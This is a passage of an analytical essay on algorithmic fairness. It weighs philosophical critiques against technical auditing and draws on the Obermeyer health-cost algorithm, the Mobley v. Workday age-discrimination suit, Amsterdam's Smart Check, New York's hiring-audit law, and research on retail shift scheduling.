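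Selbst and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than Narayanan. They think researchers drew the boundary of their analysis in the wrong place, and that by including the judges and the court, they can study fairness as a property of the whole arrangement. That won't reduce fairness to a formula, however, because fairness also depends on procedure. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but may be free to fire her for another reason, even though the outcome is the same.

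In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) objects less to limiting the analysis to the model than to limiting it to a single decision. He uses "formal algorithmic fairness" for judging a single decision by its inputs and outputs, and "substantive algorithmic fairness" for judging whether using the algorithm would reduce or reinforce social hierarchy, meaning a ranking of groups in which some dominate others.

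Green considers a risk score that never errs, which would satisfy both predictive parity and error-rate balance. But he argues that past and present discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that raise their risk of committing crimes, so a perfect score would lead courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants. The courts would appear fair while punishing them for circumstances that an unjust society had created.

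He proposes two kinds of remedy. The "relational response" reduces the difference between groups before anyone makes a decision, and the "structural response" reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them. In American college admissions, the relational response would distribute educational resources more equally, and the structural response would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

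Both responses apply to the tool that predicts which of Denise's colleagues will quit. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 500 women and 250 men who leave, and the chain would deny training to twice as many women as men. Fixed shifts would be a relational response, because they would bring the women's quitting rate down to the men's. The chain could also keep training everyone whatever the tool predicted, which would be a structural response. The metrics could still conflict, but no one would lose training because of it.

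Unlike Narayanan, Green keeps fairness as the goal and asks when an algorithm can serve it. But he also claims that risk scores make preventive detention look legitimate and hinder less punitive alternatives. Narayanan admits that claims of this kind are hard to test, though a county where judges jailed fewer people after adopting the scores would count against Green's.

### Brakes and judges

Calling an algorithm unfair need not be a category error, because it may mean that an organisation using the algorithm will make unfair decisions. Similarly, a mechanic who calls worn brakes unsafe means that a car with those brakes will take too long to stop, even though the car's safety also depends on its driver and the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term in roughly this way. It defines "algorithmic fairness" as debates about when it is fair to use machine learning in a particular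 context, and uses "fair" in its ordinary sense.

Narayanan could reply that brakes have a predictable effect on stopping, whereas the effect of a risk score depends on what judges do with it, as it did in Kentucky. This is a better argument than the charge of a category error, but it depends entirely on the third premise, which is truer of some organisations than others. At Denise's chain, store managers see only applicants who score above 60 per cent. If the model underestimates every woman's chance of staying by five points, a woman whose real chance is 63 per cent will score 58, and the manager will never know she applied, so cannot overrule the score as a judge could. The more fully an organisation automates a decision, the more closely the model's statistics match what happens to people, so the third premise is weakest for hourly workers whom software rejects before a manager sees them.

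Narayanan's own examples support this. He lists a few cases in which companies and governments responded to a discriminatory algorithm: Facebook changed its advertising system, Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, and British police altered a risk tool that seemed to flag too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these responses, and stresses how few he can find. But he is relying on his impression of publicised scandals rather than a count, and those scandals would not include a company that quietly repaired its model before launch. In the textbook, he and his co-authors called error rates a meaningful metric that might alert people to discrimination in the wider system. Error rates can do that only if they have a dependable, even if loose, connection with that system.

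The second premise is also too strong, because researchers can apply metrics to more than a model. Comparing 180 jailed Black defendants with 120 jailed white ones measures what the court did, including its judges' decisions. Ferrara treats fairness as a property of "the entire system of interactions" that produces an outcome, and still measures it. One of his examples is navigation software that speeds up traffic across a city by routing it around certain neighbourhoods, where local shops then lose passing customers. An analyst would have to look at all the routes together to find this harm, because nothing is wrong with any single driver's route.

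However, a wider view makes causes harder to establish. *Causal Humility* (2026) applies several methods of inferring causes to a standard dataset, UCI Adult. Depending on the method, a causal path that matters for fairness is present, absent or unresolved. The paper recommends that institutions accept "unresolved" as a legitimate answer and not act more forcefully than their evidence warrants. An investigator who studies a whole organisation has many more possible causes to separate than one who studies a dataset. Auditors who follow Narayanan's approach would therefore ask a more relevant question than the metrics address, but they would often be less certain of the answer.

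### Fairness relative to a context

*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pairs Narayanan's chapter with *Can We Make Algorithms Fair?* by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. According to Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli in the same book, Mitchell thinks it is morally important to try to make algorithms fair, but that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". In her view, there is no ideal definition of fairness for a system to match, and a system can be fair only within some context and with respect to something in particular.

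*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) defends a similar view by comparing fairness with usefulness. An algorithm's fairness depends on the society, the application, the data, the people affected and the time, just as a chair's usefulness depends on its surroundings. Calling a chair useful without saying what for is incomplete, but it is not a category mistake. If Mitchell is right, "this algorithm is fair" is also incomplete, and adding the context can make it true or false. On Narayanan's view, adding the context turns it into a claim about an organisation instead.

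In practice the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Suppose two chains use the same tool to predict which workers will quit, and one denies those workers training while the other offers them a bonus. Mitchell could call the tool unfair at the first chain and fair at the second, while Narayanan would call the first chain unfair and the second fair. Both would be describing the same facts, and both could object to a vendor who sold the tool everywhere certified as fair.

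Mitchell and Narayanan differ more over where to put the effort. On Mitchell's view, a developer who knows how a chain will use the tool still has a moral reason to improve the model. Narayanan would rather spend the time on the chain's procedures. His textbook is less one-sided than his chapter. *A broader view of discrimination*, which is part of the textbook, says that a wide variety of fairness interventions are necessary and that only a small fraction of them are technical fixes.

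### Designing the organisation

Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies" instead of fair algorithms. He uses "bureaucracy" neutrally, for any public or private organisation in which senior people make policies and front-line staff apply them. The designers of a bureaucracy have to decide how to set goals, turn them into policies and handle individual cases.

Setting goals for an algorithm is hard. Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover what they value only by choosing between particular policies. But software needs its goals set in advance, so the most persistent party may get its way, or engineers may pick whatever is easiest to program. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating donated organs have favoured utilitarian aims over other moral considerations, with little public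 debate.

Lindblom's point also complicates Kasy's proposal that people vote on a system's objective. Denise's colleagues might not know what avoiding a late shift change is worth, but they could choose between a cheaper schedule and a steadier one if they saw the two side by side. Narayanan therefore suggests that organisations may have to settle their goals while they build and test a model, when people can see what each goal leads to.

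Some improvements involve no model. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help. Suppose an agency has $100,000 for grants of $1,000. If it spends $20,000 on a model, it can make 80 grants. If 90 per cent go to the neediest families, it reaches 72 of those families. If it instead uses a simple rule that costs nothing and sends 75 per cent of grants to the neediest families, it can make 100 grants and reach 75 of those families.

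Reforms like these change how an organisation works, but not necessarily who controls it. Denise's chain could publish the objective of its shift software, explain every absence warning and hire someone to hear appeals, and head office could still cancel all of it next month. Narayanan wants goals to be open to public inspection and to reflect a compromise between the people with a stake in them. He doesn't say who should prevail if they can't agree, and in a private company the owners normally would. Green goes further and says, following Elizabeth Anderson, that people in lower positions should be able to take part in decisions and hold their superiors to account, for instance by electing and sanctioning them.

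Critics of power can therefore use much of Narayanan's argument, but it is not a version of the power framing. A missing appeal is a failure in how a system operates, which critics can condemn under the ethics framing as readily as a biased model. His argument is a reason not to look for that failure only in the model. The question of who controls the system remains, and the Dutch case shows why it matters. The ministers who resigned belonged to a government that had to answer to parliament and voters, whereas Denise and her colleagues cannot vote out head office.

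## The case that technical fairness work still matters

Four arguments support continuing to work on the models themselves. The first is that even if Denise and her colleagues could vote out head office, the new managers would inherit the old software and any errors in its scores. The others are that some harms are defects of a model, that measurement gives evidence to people who have little other power, and that discrimination law can't work without measurement.

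### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use commercial software to choose who gets it. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The study linked these scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

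The tool did not use race, yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The developers had trained the tool to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the tool. But spending is a poor measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest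 several reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, and distrust of doctors. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Because of this gap in spending, even a perfect prediction of cost would have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To test a fix, the researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only what each model predicted, and compared them on the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as the people it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent under the first.

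The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent in the Black share of patients above the cut-off, comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two were equally ill. No hospital could do this without knowing in advance how ill everyone would be. The manufacturer later confirmed the problem in its own national data. Combining health with cost in the prediction removed 84 per cent of the extra illness that Black patients had compared with white patients at the same score.

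Finding a better label takes some technical skill, because when the label is bad, more data can make a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* works out when this happens. For example, if Denise's chain used future warnings as a stand-in for unreliability, adding each worker's shop to the model would improve its predictions of warnings, because strict managers issue more of them. But it would also make the model's estimates of reliability less accurate, because the model would mark down punctual people with strict managers. Researchers are also developing ways to spot a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests one such method on the hospital data and identifies the better label from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

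A rough version of the substitution test is possible because doctors had a role in the programme. In a sample where 11.9 per cent of patients were Black, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the doctors' actual choices with four simulated rules for filling the same number of places.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
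| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Highest number of chronic conditions | 29.2% |

The doctors could depart from the score, as someone hearing an appeal could. Out of every 1,000 places, they gave 192 to Black patients, while choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given them 183, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing by illness instead of cost would have raised the number from 172 to 292. Repairing the model would therefore have added far more places for Black patients than letting doctors overrule it did. This comparison is slightly unfair to the power framing, because no patient had asked for a review, though patients can hardly appeal against a score they have never heard of. Doctors who knew that the score measured cost might also have overruled it more often.

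Making care as easy to get for Black patients as for equally ill white patients would also have worked. The $1,801 gap would close, and cost would be a fairer measure of need. This much larger change would do more good than a new label, which doesn't help anyone reach a doctor, but it would take far longer.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the problem as a mismatch between what hospitals wanted to know and what the tool predicted, "not model bias in the conventional sense". Kasy could add that the tool served its owners' objective, since saving money was part of the programme's purpose. The evidence points more towards an unexamined habit of predicting cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. They also note that the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely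 used tools by how well they predicted cost. When the manufacturer saw the figures, it helped to look for a better label. A hospital that wanted to find its most expensive patients would have had a reason to refuse such a change, and the harm there would have lain in the hospital's objective.

The researchers could do the audit only because they had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. Companies usually keep this information secret, so outsiders who find a disparity can often only guess at its cause.

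### Who can get the evidence

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) accepts the criticism that much technical research takes the present state of society as fixed, but argues that computing can still be useful to people who want fundamental change. Two of the four roles it describes for computing are diagnostic and formaliser. As a diagnostic, computing measures a problem, as the hospital study did. As a formaliser, it forces an institution to state its goal explicitly, which gives opponents something definite to dispute.

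Computing can also serve as a rebuttal by showing that a technical plan cannot work. In 2017 the US immigration authorities wanted software to predict which visitors would contribute to society and which would commit crimes. Fifty-four experts wrote that no computational method could do this reliably, and the authorities dropped the idea. The fourth role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. A biased algorithm can draw attention to an old injustice that had stopped being news. Narayanan quotes this idea approvingly and adds that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in the scattered human decisions it replaces.

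None of these roles requires the researcher to hold power over the institution. But a diagnosis requires records, and people with little power rarely have them. Denise can see her own warnings but not those the chain gives other people. She and her colleagues could pool what they know, but their small numbers would limit what they could detect. If 20 per cent of one group of applicants get interviews and 22 per cent of another, an auditor using the usual statistical standards needs about 6,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Denise's chain employs 2,000 people in total. Ferrara calls the range where there are too few data to detect unfairness a "no-power zone", and most groups of workers who tried to audit their own employer would be in it.

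Language models are an exception, because anyone can send them invented CVs. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned each applicant's apparent sex and race at random, so neither was related to experience, education or skills. Among applicants with comparable qualifications, the models scored women higher than men, and Black men lower than other applicants. With a fixed cut-off score, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

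Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the task more like real hiring by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best tenth of applicants. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help. Karvonen and Marks then found and neutralised the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, which usually reduced the gap to below 1 per cent.

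The two studies have different results on how the models treat Black men, so a well-meaning employer who guessed at the direction of the bias and corrected for it might have made things worse. Both studies also have limits. Testing with invented CVs shows how a model scores text, but not how a vendor has built it into a product or what a recruiter does with the score. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so an employer couldn't rely on an old audit and would need to keep auditing the models it uses.

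Outside testing can also reveal problems unrelated to race or sex. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favour CVs they wrote themselves. In simulations covering 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. An audit that only compared women with men could miss this bias completely.

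### What discrimination law requires

American law prohibits intentional discrimination. It can also prohibit disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule excludes one group more than another. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them did well.

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other traits, a disparate-impact case has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for its business. Even if this defence succeeds, the applicant wins by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served its purpose.

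Suppose a chain's hiring model selects 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and 80 per cent of the people it selects stay for six months. The developers could train another model on the same records that selects 26 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, with the same proportion staying. The chain would lose nothing by switching, but nobody will know the second model is possible unless someone builds it. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that such alternatives usually exist because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. They think companies should have a legal duty to search for them. A rejected applicant can't search for them because she doesn't have the records or the model.

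The second step also partly answers Narayanan's complaint that bias audits ignore whether hiring tools work. Once an applicant proves a disparity, the employer has to show that the tool is related to the job, which would be difficult for a video-interview tool that gives people higher scores for having a bookshelf behind them. Measuring group differences can therefore force an employer to produce evidence of validity that it would never have volunteered.

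The most important test of these rules for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that the platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. At about one offer for every 13 applications, a hundred rejections seem very unusual, though some jobs attract far more applicants than others. Mobley's record alone can't show why employers rejected him, because that requires comparing large numbers of applicants.

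Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) reasons that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older people has the same answer for all of them, even if employers use the recommendations differently. The order was preliminary and did not find that any discrimination had occurred.

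The federal age law protects applicants less than Title VII. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if it never looked for a less discriminatory alternative. Workday argued in January 2026 that this law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin ruled for the applicants and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

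By then the applicants had lost an important dispute over evidence. Workday had tested its software for bias, and on 29 May the court ruled that it could keep the test data secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them. In the same order, the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because, as CDF Labor Law (2026) reports, its contracts make those data the customers' property.

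In November, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday argued, among other things, that the applicants' own expert had not analysed age. The expert could not have done so, because the data the applicants obtained did not include anyone's age. This is strong evidence that measurement does not naturally help people with little power. The company that controlled the system could measure it and keep the results to itself, then point out that its opponents had no measurements.

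Workday's more substantial argument is that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If the software caused the rejections, one would expect a difference. But most job applications are rejected anyway, so a modest increase could easily go unnoticed in applicants' accounts. Comparing rejection rates by age across the two groups of employers would help settle the question. On 9 March 2027, Lin will hear both Workday's request and the applicants' request to proceed as a class.

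The federal government itself has largely stopped using disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop relying on it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on measuring the effects of hiring algorithms was later deleted. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close their remaining disparate-impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

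A president can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in 2025 that private lawsuits and state agencies would take over from federal agencies, which is roughly what has happened in Workday's case. In June 2026 Lin let the applicants pursue claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, as Maatman and colleagues explain. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 goes further. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), it bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

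But a private lawsuit depends heavily on the people who bring it. In January 2026, according to Law360, Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could represent a class, citing evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel". A federal agency could investigate without an applicant having to find a capable lawyer willing to wait years for payment. Enforcing discrimination law requires technical measurement, as the third argument claims, but it also requires someone with the power to demand the data.

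### When the public is in charge

The hospital case also supports the argument that changing who controls a bad model does not fix it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed and used similar tools that predicted cost. If the patients had taken over the manufacturer, the tool would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were, and someone would still have had to discover why.

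Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is a harder case for technical work. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* jointly reported on it in 2025. The city wanted software called Smart Check to choose which benefit applications its staff should investigate. Its developers did much of what fairness researchers recommend. They used only 15 characteristics, left out nationality and gender, chose a type of model people could interpret, and brought in outside experts. The city also consulted a council that included benefit recipients.

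An early version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and in tests the gap largely disappeared. When the city tried the model on new applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project after spending about €500,000 on it, not counting consultants.

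Balancing a model's errors on old records had not kept them balanced on new ones. If a vendor had sold the repaired model with a certificate of fairness, the certificate would have stopped being true as soon as a city used the model. The council members had also objected to the project for a reason no repair could address. They didn't want the city to treat people who asked for help as suspects, which it would still have done with a model whose error rates were equal.

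Yet the city knew that Smart Check had failed because it had measured the model's errors during a trial and compared its work with that of caseworkers. Without these measurements, the city might have kept using a model that looked fair in tests. Having an elected government did not improve the model's predictions, but it may have made it easier for Amsterdam to admit that they were bad. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, another elected government let innocent parents be accused under its system for years. The two cases suggest that democratic control works much better when somebody tests the system and the people in charge will act on the results.

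### Audits that employers can ignore

New York City tried to make testing compulsory with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's selection rates by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. According to Mills, the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation for each day it continues.

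Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an employer with embarrassing audit results can decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

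Official enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who get no notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

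Even full compliance with the law would have done little for some applicants. The law doesn't require auditors to look at age or disability, so it would not have helped with the age claim against Workday. It also sets no minimum selection rate for a tool. An employer could publish a large disparity and keep using the software, and a rejected applicant would still have to sue.

New York's experience supports the power framing because it is evidence against relying on audits that employers control. It provides less evidence on whether the measurements themselves are worthwhile, since so few employers published them. The same calculations might lead to very different outcomes if a regulator could inspect any hiring tool, decide whether the law covered it and require the employer to hand over its records.

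Better enforcement would not answer the charge that audits lend legitimacy to tools that don't work, and it could make the problem worse. Suppose 50 per cent of the men who apply for a job are qualified and 35 per cent of the women are, because the men have had more training. A tool that picked out exactly the qualified applicants would select women at 70 per cent of the men's rate. A lottery would select both groups at the same rate and get a perfect result in the audit. If employers bought the tool with the better published audit results, they would buy the lottery. There might be good reasons to prefer the lottery, or to train more women, but an employer that believed it was buying an accurate prediction would have been misled.

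This criticism applies to audits that compare only selection rates, the kind New York requires. The hospital audit compared patients' scores with their health, and so found that the tool was unfair and did not measure what hospitals thought it measured. For a hiring tool, an auditor could follow the people an employer hired and check whether those with higher scores did the job better, and whether a given score meant the same thing for women and men. This would take longer and cost more than counting who got an interview. It would also require unbiased performance records, and it would not show how rejected applicants would have done. But it would quickly expose a lottery, because people with high scores would be no better at the job than people with low ones.

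## Automated decisions about hourly workers

Following new hires to see how they do the job would test only the software's hiring decisions. Employers now also use software to make decisions about hours, pay and dismissal. Researchers have run a randomised experiment on schedules, but on automated dismissal they have little more than surveys and companies' own statements.

In 2018 American employers paid 81.9 million people by the hour, or 58.5 per cent of everyone earning a wage or salary, according to government figures cited in *Essential Work* (Rieke, Janardan and colleagues, 2021). Hourly workers include well-paid nurses and electricians, but most of the evidence here comes from shops and restaurants.

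Platform workers, such as Uber drivers and DoorDash couriers, are in a similar position, although they are paid by the task. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) describes algorithmic systems that set these workers' pay, assign their tasks and can suspend them. Their legal status differs from Denise's because large American platforms treat them as independent contractors, who don't get the minimum wage or paid sick leave. Human Rights Watch considers this a misclassification because the companies control so much of the work.

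The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are workers. It upheld an employment tribunal's view that their working time includes time spent logged in and available for a trip. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, point out that Uber still pays drivers only for driving to a passenger and for the trip itself.

### Hiring

Large employers usually run job applications through an applicant tracking system, which collects people's answers, gives them tests and can reject anyone who doesn't meet a set condition. To see what applicants go through, Rieke and colleagues at the non-profit Upturn applied for one entry-level job at each of 15 companies with more than 200,000 American employees. They used a real name and a generic CV with a little retail experience.

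Thirteen of the companies asked when the applicant could work. Walmart's form also required applicants to agree to be available at those times if hired. Five companies gave personality tests, and some of the questions had no obvious connection to work such as stacking shelves. Walmart asked applicants to choose between "Most people can be trusted" and "It is smart to question people's intentions". Home Depot asked whether dropping litter in a park would trouble them less if it was already dirty.

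Four of the 15 companies invited the applicant to a next step, two sent rejections and nine never replied. When the researchers reapplied to Walmart, they learned that they had failed its assessment, but not which part.

Rieke and colleagues could see what employers asked applicants, but not how the applications were scored or ranked, or whether a person read them. A company that didn't reply might have rejected the applicant automatically or had no vacancy. To find out whether the litter question affects an application's outcome, a researcher would have to send the same employer many applications that differed only in that answer.

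Later evidence fills only part of this gap. The 2025 tests of language models used invented CVs, and in the Workday lawsuit the court let the company keep its bias tests secret.

Much of what Rieke and colleagues found was old technology, such as personality tests, which they call a traditional selection procedure. Employers discriminated long before they had software, but software lets them give one test to every applicant at a national chain and reject people without anyone reading their answers. Upturn's earlier research found that predictive hiring tools rarely automate job offers but often automate rejections. Walmart and CVS used tests with the same title and instructions, so someone who struggles with that kind of test may struggle at both companies.

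### From a forecast to a shift

Shift software uses the hours that applicants say they are available. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a retailer typically turns a forecast into a schedule. The finance department looks up a shop's sales or customer numbers for the same week a year earlier, and an algorithm adjusts them for business trends and the weather. Another algorithm converts the result into hours of labour. The software assigns those hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to their availability.

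Suppose a shop sold $50,000 of goods in one week last year, and the forecast for the same week this year is 4 per cent lower, at $48,000. If head office allows one hour of labour for every $125 of sales, the shop gets 384 hours. Three full-time employees take 120 of them. The remaining 264 hours come to 12 each if the shop has 22 part-timers, or about 20 each if it has 13. With the same forecast, how much each part-timer earns depends on how many the shop has hired.

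In a 2016 survey cited by Williams and colleagues, 80 per cent of hourly workers had hours that varied from week to week, by an average of 38 per cent of their usual hours. Forty per cent knew their schedule no more than a week ahead. At the clothing chain Gap, changes in customer numbers explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours, although retailers generally say that varying customer numbers make unstable schedules unavoidable. Store managers blamed much of the remaining variation on head office, which changed promotions and deliveries at the last minute. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare for it.

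So a perfect forecast of customers would still leave a lot of instability. A broader forecast might include deliveries and promotions, but only if head office decided on them earlier and kept to its decisions.

Workers with unstable schedules tend to have poor health. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, which uses the Shift Project's surveys of retail and food service workers, reports that 64 per cent of those who had had a shift cancelled were in psychological distress, compared with less than half of the others. Workers with unpredictable schedules also slept worse. The schedules may not be the cause, because jobs with unstable hours also tend to pay badly, and a worker who is worried about rent may sleep badly whatever her shifts are. Separating the effect of the schedule from the effect of the job requires changing the schedule while keeping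 the rest of the job the same.

### Changing the schedule but keeping the software

Williams and colleagues ran an experiment at 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Just before it began, Gap told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they started. Nineteen stores then made further changes, and the other nine were the comparison group. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random, but kept the three that had helped develop the changes in the group that made them.

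In the 19 stores, workers could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Managers tried to keep start and finish times the same every day and each person's shifts similar every week. They promised a core group at least 20 hours but did not firmly guarantee them. Thirteen of the stores also received extra staff hours.

The scheduling software kept producing schedules, but managers usually overrode them in part or in full. The experiment is useful for the substitution test because it changed how managers treated workers without changing the software.

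Schedules became slightly more consistent. For a worker with average experience, the variation in weekly hours relative to her average fell by 4 per cent. If she averaged 20 hours a week, her hours would typically have differed from that by about 14.2 before the change and about 13.6 afterwards. Most workers didn't get more hours. In Williams, Lambert and colleagues' *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (2019), workers rated their sleep 6 to 8 per cent better, but the evidence that stress or money problems had eased was mixed. Before the changes, 51 per cent of the workers had reported at least moderate difficulty affording food, a problem that steadier shifts alone would not fix.

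The stores benefited more clearly. The 2018 report estimated that median sales rose by 7 per cent. A version published in a journal in 2022 put the increase at 3.3 per cent and found that the stores used 1.8 per cent less labour, according to the scheduling site Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?* By either estimate, Gap's previous scheduling had been losing it money. But using less labour also meant fewer paid hours for the staff to share.

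The experiment probably understates what stable scheduling can do, because the comparison stores had also begun giving two weeks' notice and stopped using on-call shifts. Those two changes show how much the software can matter. On-call shifts disappeared immediately because Gap changed the software so that managers could no longer schedule them. Two weeks' notice depended on managers, and stores adopted it more slowly. At three stores where managers kept leaving, few schedules came out on time.

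Gap's workers gained no rights from this, and when the study ended, the company cut the notice period from two weeks to ten days.

Seattle tried changing workers' rights instead. Since 2017 its Secure Scheduling law has required retail and food-service companies with at least 500 employees to publish schedules two weeks ahead, and to pay workers extra for later changes and for shifts less than ten hours apart. *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) compares hourly workers in Seattle with people who worked for the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. The researchers recruited workers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and surveyed them before the law and during the following two years.

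The share of Seattle workers whose shifts changed at the last minute without extra pay fell by 19 percentage points. It also fell by 6 points in the other cities, so the study subtracts 6 from 19 to estimate that the law reduced the share by 13 points.

| | Seattle before the law | Estimated effect after two years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice | 57% | −11 |
| Last-minute changes without extra pay | 70% | −13 |
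| On-call shifts | 26% | −7 (uncertain) |
| Closing one day and opening the next | 37% | −6 (uncertain) |
| Good or very good sleep | 30% | +11 |
| At least one hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | 60% | −10 |
| Very or pretty happy | 76% | +7 |

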